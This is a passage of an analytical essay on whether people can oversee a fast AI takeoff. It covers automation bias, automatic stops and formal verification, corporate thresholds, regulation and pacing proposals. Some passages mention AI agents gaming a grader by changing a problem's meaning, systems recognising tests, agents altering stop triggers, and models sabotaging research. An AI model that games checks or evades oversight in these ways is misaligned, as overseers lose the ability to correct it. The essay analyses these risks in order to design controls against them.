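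People find it much harder to be good backups for machines that usually work. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have to take over in the most difficult situations with less practice than they would have had without the machine. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise taking over.

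Bainbridge also pointed out that when people use a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, a person assigned to check those decisions often cannot tell which ones are wrong. This problem applies directly to advanced AI.

People also tend to defer to machines. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it includes both following bad advice and missing problems that the machine doesn't flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. When an automated aid didn't flag an event, participants who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves.

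Experience gives people some protection against wrong advice from an AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all groups classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%. Even the most experienced did much worse than they did with correct suggestions, though the study doesn't show exactly how AI researchers would behave.

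Skills can fade within months. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the change and 22% after. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. But if the decline reflects lost practice, a takeoff lasting several years would give the people overseeing AI more than enough time to lose their skills too.

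Engineered controls work the same way at any hour, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Their main weakness is that they do only what someone specified. They can also fail together. If two automatic monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.01%. But if they are copies of the same AI model, with a shared blind spot that covers 0.5% of dangerous actions, both will miss at least 0.5%, which is fifty times as many. A third copy would have the same blind spot, so adding it would hardly help.

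A person who reviews an AI's reports may share its blind spots. This is a reason to give reviewers some evidence that hasn't passed through the AI, and regular practice at finding faults without its help.

### What has to be ready in advance

How much time people need to prepare an engineered control depends on what kind it is.

| Control | Work that people must do beforehand | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
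| Limits on access and resources | decide what the system needs and close off the rest | someone leaves a connection open or grants an exception |
| Automatic stops | choose what triggers a stop and test it | the trigger misses the danger, or fires so often that staff ignore it |
| Goals trained into the system | choose the goals, train them in and test the result | the system behaves well only in situations like those in training |
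| Machine-checked proof | state the required property exactly and prove it | the property or the assumptions are wrong |

Limits on access and resources are usually the quickest controls to set up. They work even if nobody recognises bad behaviour, because a system with no connection to a network can't attack it. But they make the system less useful, so companies have an incentive to loosen them. They also work only if they are actually in place. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its staff wrongly believed that the models had no internet access.

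Automatic stops are a form of runtime monitoring, which checks a system's actions while it is running. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on AI agents, and the only approach it covers that companies have been shown to use in production. However, its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. In one experiment the survey reviews, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, if a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving money between accounts, the records may be left inconsistent.

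Unlike the other controls, goals trained into a system stay with it even when it isn't being monitored. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But people can't inspect a goal as they can a network connection. They have to infer it from behaviour, and a system that recognises tests may give them misleading evidence. They also have to repeat at least some of this work for every new generation of systems. Trained goals may therefore need more time than any other control on the list, and a short takeoff leaves the least time for them.

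### How AI is making proofs faster

Until recently, formal verification seemed far too slow for a takeoff. It means proving mathematically that software has a certain property for every input the proof covers. Someone states the property in a precise language and constructs a proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Testing can't do this for most programs because they have too many possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and trying a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

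The classic example of formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Even if ten people had divided the work perfectly, it would have taken them two years, too long to finish during a one-year takeoff.

AI has greatly shortened the time formal verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and fixed some of them before proving the libraries secure. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal-methods specialist describes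 using AI to build and verify a stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The specialist doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same.

The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires, whereas the proofs for the 123 libraries cover narrower security properties, so these projects are not directly comparable to seL4. For example, one kind of proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads at once or other kinds of chip. It also doesn't show that the library gives correct answers, since a program can return the wrong number without crashing.

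Researchers are already closing some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but much more widely used. The proof is about the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the original program correctly.

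People can rely on these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) says of AI proof writers, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This makes proofs unusually suitable for a takeoff, when AI would produce far more work than people could read. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says the project on the 123 libraries involved a billion lines of proof code. At a thousand lines an hour, a person would need more than 500 years of full-time work to read them.

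But people still have to read and understand what the proof proves. DeepMind's agents had also submitted work in a computer-checkable language, and they got around the grader by changing the meaning of the problem. The same thing can happen by accident if an engineer specifies the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing the right properties, models and assumptions. Their example is Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalise part of the company's code, and got 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say the exercise doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

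*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof depends on, including the property, the model of the system, the assumptions, and the match between that model and the system in use. A proof can be flawless even if one of these is wrong. For example, a proof that a program never sends data to an unapproved address is of little use if someone approved the wrong address.

AI can also help write the properties, but less reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that when AI translates ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually grammatical but often don't mean what the person intended. A checker will not catch that kind of error. AI therefore saves a lot of time on the proof but much less on deciding what to prove, which depends on human judgement.

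For advanced AI, the most important properties are also the hardest to prove. Nobody knows how to state "this system will not try to take control from people" precisely enough to prove it about a large neural network. Engineers can more realistically prove properties of the ordinary software around the network, such as the program that limits its access or the one that shuts it down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly says that formal verification can't eliminate every risk, but can secure substantial parts of vulnerable systems and rule out whole classes of weakness at once.

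### Let machines stop the process and people restart it

Human judgement and engineered controls work well together if a machine may stop a process but only people may restart it. The machine responds within seconds, and people then have as long as they need to understand what happened, because the harm isn't growing while they think. An automatic stop can therefore make human judgement usable in cases where people would otherwise respond too slowly.

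The reason for treating stopping and restarting differently is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs a company S, and letting a real danger continue costs D. If p is the probability that the danger is real, stopping is worthwhile when

p × D > S

If a stop costs $1 million and the danger would cost $10 billion, the company should stop even if the chance of real danger is only a little above 1 in 10,000. A simple control can trigger the stop, since it doesn't have to be right very often. Restarting requires evidence that the danger has passed, and usually an explanation of what went wrong.

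Some stops can end without a person's approval. Trading in E-mini contracts resumed automatically after five seconds, which was reasonable because the pause was likely to fix the problem. An automatic restart would not have helped at Knight, where the faulty code would have carried on as before. When an AI system has just tried to get around its restrictions, people should assume that the cause is still there until they have found it.

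This design still depends on people, and too many false alarms can wear them out. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If an automatic stop were wrong about one decision in a million, it would halt work by mistake about 1,000 times a month. If each restart took a person half an hour, that would add up to 500 hours a month, about the working time of four reviewers. A large company can afford to employ them, but reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real one will soon expect every alarm to be false. They may then approve restarts without much thought, just as many reviewers now leave fewer comments on each line of AI-written code.

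A company can set up several levels of stop. A minor alarm might pause a single agent, while only a serious one would halt a whole training run and require senior staff to investigate. The company also has to keep the stops out of reach of the systems they apply to. If an agent can change the trigger, or write the report that persuades people to restart, the stop gives much less protection.

Permissions that expire are useful for slower problems that may never trigger an alarm. For example, a company could let an AI system work on its successor for two weeks at a time, and the work would stop unless a person renewed the permission. If people are slow or distracted, the work is delayed rather than continuing unsupervised.

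Stopping also has to leave things in a safe state. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling for a long time. Halting an AI training run is easy by comparison, but halting an AI system that manages a hospital or an electricity grid could hurt people immediately, so its designers would need to arrange for something else to take over. Without a backup, each new use of AI makes S larger and gives people a stronger reason not to stop.

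Competition has a similar effect, because a company that stops for a month may lose its lead. Rules that apply to every developer could reduce that risk, but they take longer to set up than a control inside one company.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give up some decisions for good. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at a task such as preventing disasters, insisting on human control would lead to more deaths. They compare this to self-driving cars, where it makes sense for people to drive less if the cars have fewer accidents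 than they do.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Executives at other companies objected to the idea of handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference the same month.

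Amodei replied on the day Mills's article appeared, denying any wish for people to surrender their free will to AI: "it's absurd to suggest that I do". In the post, which Castro quotes, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. Amodei doesn't think a country should have a dictator just because one might make decisions faster than a parliament.

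Amodei also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei. However, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that the reply did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

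The three stated positions are close. None of these executives proposes that AI should govern, and all sell systems that make more and more decisions. They differ mainly in emphasis, and perhaps in which tasks they would eventually hand over to AI.

Under the response-time rule, a machine may well be the better choice for deciding when a car brakes, because a car often has to brake in less than a second. People can still control the policy on self-driving cars, since they have months to compare accident records and take the cars off the road if they turn out to be dangerous.

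Weapons are a harder case, because an enemy can shorten the time available for human judgement. Mills reports Amodei's view that democracies may one day need fully autonomous weapons to defend themselves if their enemies use them first. If one side's weapons respond in milliseconds, the other side can't safely wait for a person to decide, so control can pass to machines even if neither side wants it to.

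AI research is hard to place on either side of Amodei's distinction, because training a new AI system is a task but also helps determine how much control people will have later. Amodei warned in the same reply that if AI builds successive generations too autonomously, its abilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. Amodei therefore wants meaningful human supervision to remain, and thinks deployment may sometimes have to slow down or stop. People don't have to decide within seconds whether to start a new generation, so the main pressure to leave that decision to AI comes from competition and cost.

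People could also keep the right to overrule AI but lose the ability to exercise that right. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A parliament could then still have the legal power to take decisions back from AI, but if it had no one left who knew how to make them, it would have to ask the AI what to do.

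## How long companies and governments take to respond

A parliament that still knows how to take a decision back from AI may do so too late. Institutions respond to a problem in stages, and each stage adds to their response time:

response time = detection + agreement + decision + implementation + enforcement

Detection is the time until someone notices the problem, and agreement is the time until the people who must act accept that it is real. They then need time to decide what to do and to carry out the decision. Enforcement is the time it takes to make everyone else comply. The stages can overlap, as when officials draft a law while experts still argue about the evidence, but one stage that takes years makes the whole response slow.

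| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | searching logs and test results for signs of trouble | getting access to a company's private data |
| Agreement | running further tests, answering objections | persuading people who would lose money or power if the problem were real |
| Decision | drafting, translating and comparing proposals | hearings, negotiations and votes |
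| Implementation | writing software, training staff | hiring people, giving companies fair notice |
| Enforcement | finding violations | letting the accused reply and appeal |

Many of the delays in the last column protect people. A consultation lets those affected by a rule point out what its drafters missed, and an appeal lets a court correct a regulator. Suppose a law takes two years, including eight months of research, drafting and translation. If AI did that work instantly, the law would still take 16 months. A parliament could eliminate the rest by voting an hour after it received the text, but its members would be approving a law they had not read.

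### A warning threshold inside one company

A company should be able to respond faster than a government because it needs approval only from its own leadership. Anthropic has a threshold meant as a warning that AI is speeding up AI research, and the dates of the 2026 assessments against that threshold are public.

The threshold appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can meet it either by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or through "dramatic acceleration". For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations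 without such help. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Readers pointed out that the February version of the policy could also refer to doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic reworded it in April.

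| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | cut-off date for the models covered in Anthropic's next risk report |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed it |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met |

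Anthropic's declaration came 118 days after the July cut-off. That gap is better evidence of how long people can take to agree when a measurement is close to a limit than of how late the declaration was. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

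In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders learned of this 12 weeks after the public report came out. Brinsa argues that when a model is helping to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

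Even people with full access would have needed time to detect the change. Suppose a company's scores normally rise by one point a month, and each measurement could be off by three points. If progress doubles, the gap between the scores and the old trend grows by one point a month, so it takes three months to exceed the measurement error. If progress becomes ten times as fast, it takes ten days, provided the company has new scores that often. Larger accelerations are therefore easier to detect, but they also leave less time to respond.

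In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, Zinner reports, the company added that this had already happened. Prior expectations may also have slowed recognition. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

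Some problems take much longer to detect because nobody is measuring the right thing. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to block dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company did not notice the gap for eleven months.

### What the declaration changed

Anthropic said it based the November declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

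The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before the benchmark trend confirms a change. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it expected to speed up progress, by how much or when, and it redacted forecasts from METR's report. Four days before the declaration, Cotra had concluded from METR's evidence about current progress that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so the company and an outside reader reached the same conclusion on different grounds.

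Declaring the threshold met completed only the first two stages. Under the policy, Anthropic's plans at that point include ambitious security research, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and logging all critical AI development work so that AI can search the logs for threats. The policy does not automatically require the company to stop development. Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on what its competitors are doing, because it thinks that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace.

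Anthropic said on 2 November that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control over the design of new models, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. A month later, it still listed the July version of the policy as current. Anthropic can move faster, since it had issued five versions between late February and early July. This flexibility also lets a company loosen its rules quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

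Anthropic's reporting schedule is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier, and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. A published outside review of a change that happens just after one cut-off date could therefore take about eight months. For a model that adds significantly to the risk, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days, but that period starts only when the company determines that the model adds this much risk.

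Reviews can also take longer than planned. METR (2026) published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May, more than two months after Anthropic's February report. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, and expected the company to revise the report.

### A voluntary accord

The US government acted quickly in the autumn of 2026 by asking companies for promises instead of passing a law. On 29 September, companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence."

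The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, and 65 of those days had passed when the White House announced it. The second falls after 124 days. If everyone meets both deadlines, the auditors will be in place a month before the standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first. The schedule could be short partly because the commitments are voluntary and no legislature had to vote on them. However, a company that breaks them may face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

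### Seven years for a law

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, has taken far longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, in a draft with no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and they had to add such rules. Negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

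Between the deal and entry into force, lawyers checked the text, translators prepared it in the EU's 24 official languages, and the Parliament and the member states formally approved it. AI could probably have shortened the checking and translation by months, but it could not have replaced the approvals or the nearly three years of bargaining before them.

Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants, were meant to start in August 2026. Technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and the EU postponed the duties with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, and enforcement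 comes later. Those dates are more than six and a half and more than seven years, respectively, after the original law was proposed.

The same amendment shows that the EU can act faster on a narrow problem. It banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026), just over a year after the Commission first proposed the amendment. A rule against one obviously harmful product needs less bargaining and fewer technical standards than rules for hiring, education and medical software.

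### Thirteen years before the drafting began

Treaties also need the consent of governments that distrust one another. In 2013, the members of a UN convention on inhumane weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others support.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text becomes a new protocol to the convention, it will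 take effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it, in mid-2029 at the earliest. Countries that do not join could still build the weapons.

Most of the 13 years were spent on the agreement and decision stages, which AI is least able to shorten. AI could translate every speech and produce a hundred compromise drafts overnight, but better drafting would not help much where governments want different things.

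### Which responses fit into a takeoff?

Suppose each of these processes started on the first day of a takeoff and took as long as it did in reality.

| Response | Time taken | One-month takeoff | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, from signing to first deadline | 13 weeks | too late | a quarter over | under 3% over |
| Anthropic's threshold, from the July cut-off to the declaration | 17 weeks | too late | a third over | about 3% over |
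| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first postponed duties | 6 years 7 months | too late | too late | two thirds over |
| UN weapons talks, up to the start of drafting | 13 years | too late | too late | too late |

The first two rows understate how long the institutions take to respond, because each leaves out some of the stages. The accord's time excludes the period before anyone signed it, and Anthropic's excludes any time spent acting on the threshold.

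In a one-month takeoff, executives can give orders, engineers can switch systems off, and officials can use powers they already have. A year also allows time for new company policies, voluntary agreements, and perhaps an emergency law. Ten years is enough for ordinary legislation, though hardly for a second law to correct the first one's mistakes. A treaty could be concluded in that time only if negotiations went much faster than the weapons talks, or if governments had done most of the negotiating beforehand.

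These percentages measure time, and ability may rise very unevenly over that time. Suppose a ten-year takeoff consists of ten doublings of ability, each taking half as long as the last. The first takes about five years and the second about two and a half. A law that took effect two thirds of the way through would do so before the second doubling was complete, when AI was less than four times as capable as at the start. That is early in a takeoff that eventually raises ability about a thousandfold. But the remaining doublings would take little more than three years, so the law would soon apply to systems that lawmakers had never seen when they wrote it.

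### Too many decisions at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that institutions would face many such problems in quick succession. They expect AI that can do the work of human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Institutions would then have to make decisions that are hard to reverse about new weapons, new ways to seize political power and the rights of digital minds.

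"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a scenario in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

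MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about technology developing ten times as fast while people think and talk at their usual speed. (If people sped up equally, history would simply run faster.) They compare the mismatch to living through a century of inventions while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Elections and budgets would keep their usual schedules. Institutions also learn by trial and error, often over decades, so the next problem would arrive before they had learned from the last.

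The workload grows even if each decision takes no longer than before:

decisions in progress = new decisions per year × years per decision

Suppose the technologies of a normal century require 20 major laws, and each law takes three years. A parliament would then be working on an average of 0.6 of these laws at a time. If the same technologies arrived within ten years, it would need two new laws a year and would be working on six at once, with the same experts, committee hours and public attention divided among them.

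MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every problem for superintelligent advisers to solve. Some problems will come before there is a superintelligence people can trust, and some solutions work only if adopted early. For example, rival countries have a reason to sign an agreement to share power while none of them knows who will build the strongest AI, but a country that has already pulled ahead would give up power by signing. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such advisers could help a great deal, and they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

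They therefore propose starting the slow parts now. Governments could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and begin designing institutions for the new areas of law. Developers could build AI tools for negotiation and decision-making early enough for people to test them before they are urgently needed. Officials who already understand the issues would also need less time to agree when a decision is due.

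### Can a crisis speed institutions up?

Ordinary response times may be too pessimistic a guide, because institutions often move much faster in an emergency. The US investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later, the Treasury sent Congress a proposal of about three pages, asking for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, and US share prices fell by almost 9% that day. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October, and the president signed it the same day. The bill became law 18 days after the bankruptcy, which is fast enough to fit even into a one-month takeoff.

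However, two Treasury staff had already written an emergency plan in April 2008 that discussed buying mortgage assets and, as an alternative, putting money directly into banks. The government chose to put money into banks within weeks of the law passing. It made the first payments on 28 October, 43 days after the bankruptcy, which is longer than a one-month takeoff would last.

Permanent rules also took much longer than the emergency response. Congress did not pass its main reform of the financial system until July 2010, and banks had until July 2015 to comply with its ban on most trading for their own profit. Handing out money requires much less agreement than regulating an industry, and overseeing AI would mostly require regulation.

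Governments can also negotiate treaties quickly after a crisis. In the summer after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. But they had been discussing a ban since the mid-1950s, and they finished quickly partly because they left out underground tests, for which they could not agree on inspections.

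During the 2008 financial crisis, non-specialists could see that something was wrong, and each day of delay did visible damage. An AI takeoff might give an equally clear warning early, such as a serious but limited accident. But the first sign that convinces a legislature could also come after people have lost the ability to correct the problem. Until then, the evidence may be disputed figures that a company has partly redacted.

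A government could prepare for this by drafting an emergency law in advance and naming the conditions that bring it into force. That would save most of the time needed to decide, but people would still have to recognise that the conditions had been met. Anthropic wrote its threshold months before needing it, and in early November informed readers still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. The law would therefore have to specify who makes that judgement, what private data they can see and what happens if they cannot agree by a fixed date.

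## Ways to slow the process on purpose

If a takeoff would be too fast for governments and companies to respond to, they can try to slow it down. Nobody fully controls its length, because it depends partly on how hard AI is to improve. But companies decide how many chips to use for research, how soon to use a new model to develop its successor, and how long to wait for test results, and governments can restrict all of these decisions.

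In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability. The idea has become popular faster than anyone has worked out the details. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that while nobody knows what pacing would involve, opponents will attack measures its supporters don't want, and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive.

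### The lead as a budget

A developer that slows down alone uses up its lead. If it is nine months ahead, it can spend up to nine extra months on caution before its nearest rival catches up. It could stop work for nine months, or work at half speed for 18 months and lose half a month of its lead every month.

How long a leading company can slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast its rival moves. A rival that is nine months behind can do nine months of work in three if its research becomes three times as fast. If it steals the leader's model, it catches up as soon as it has the model running. It can also copy the model more slowly through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best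 closed ones by about four months. A company with a nine-month lead over its main competitor may therefore have only about four months before anyone can download an equivalent model.

Companies that slow down can also slow their rivals. Lifland and colleagues point out that if US companies paused, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Chinese companies could still copy what the US companies had already built, so they might catch up just as quickly, but they would have to do their own research to get further.

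### What a company or regulator could limit

The main proposals limit different parts of AI development, so they need different kinds of enforcement.

| Method | What it limits | Who would check | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoint | how capable AI may become before safeguards are ready | outside evaluators working inside the company | tests miss an ability, or a model jumps past the checkpoint |
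| Cap on computing power | the share of chips used to make AI more capable | auditors of the company's computing records | the company hides or mislabels work, or buys more chips |
| Compulsory delay | how new a model may be if it does AI research | auditors of which models do which work | staff use newer models on chips nobody monitors |
| Human approval | the start of each new generation | company leaders or a regulator | people approve what they don't understand |
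| Full halt | all training of more capable models | a regulator, perhaps with data-centre operators | rivals continue, and unused progress builds up |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for something close to checkpoints. Companies would keep training models but would have to take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. These evaluators would first get the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to provide and the White House accord encourages elsewhere. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

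A checkpoint delays development only when the safeguards are late. But evaluators have to recognise the relevant level of ability before a model passes it. The dispute over Anthropic's own threshold showed that this can be hard even for people with access to a company's private data.

A cap on computing power doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a model is. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, that companies should use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by using it for secret work on more capable models. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety.

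Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a direct cap on the share of computing power that a company can use for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. Their example is a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

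A percentage cap also loosens as a company buys more chips. Going from 64% to 15% cuts the computing power for capabilities research by more than three quarters. But if the company's total triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, 15% of the new total will equal the original 64% after about 16 months. More efficient algorithms would offset the cut even sooner, so a regulator would need to keep lowering the cap to maintain its effect.

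Lifland and colleagues also consider letting companies use a model for AI research only after some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. With a nine-month delay, at least nine months would separate each model from its successor, and people could study the model before it helped build the next one. The delay would also postpone any attempt by the model to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

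A nine-month delay before researchers can use a new model matters more as progress speeds up. If ability doubles every nine months, researchers have to work with a model half as capable as the newest one. If it doubles every month, their model is only 1/512 as capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore describes compute caps and delays as complementary, with caps slowing research immediately and delays having more long-term benefits. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as delays or slightly better, and would support whichever is more politically feasible. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger prefers to restrict how companies use new models internally.

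Caps and delays reduce risk only indirectly. Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, for example by requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. A company could then choose the cheapest way to comply, such as switching to a less efficient but safer algorithm. However, assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure, and an incompetent or malicious government could misuse the discretion this gives them. A company that always used its full allowance would also create a cumulative risk of about 11% over one year and 70% over ten.

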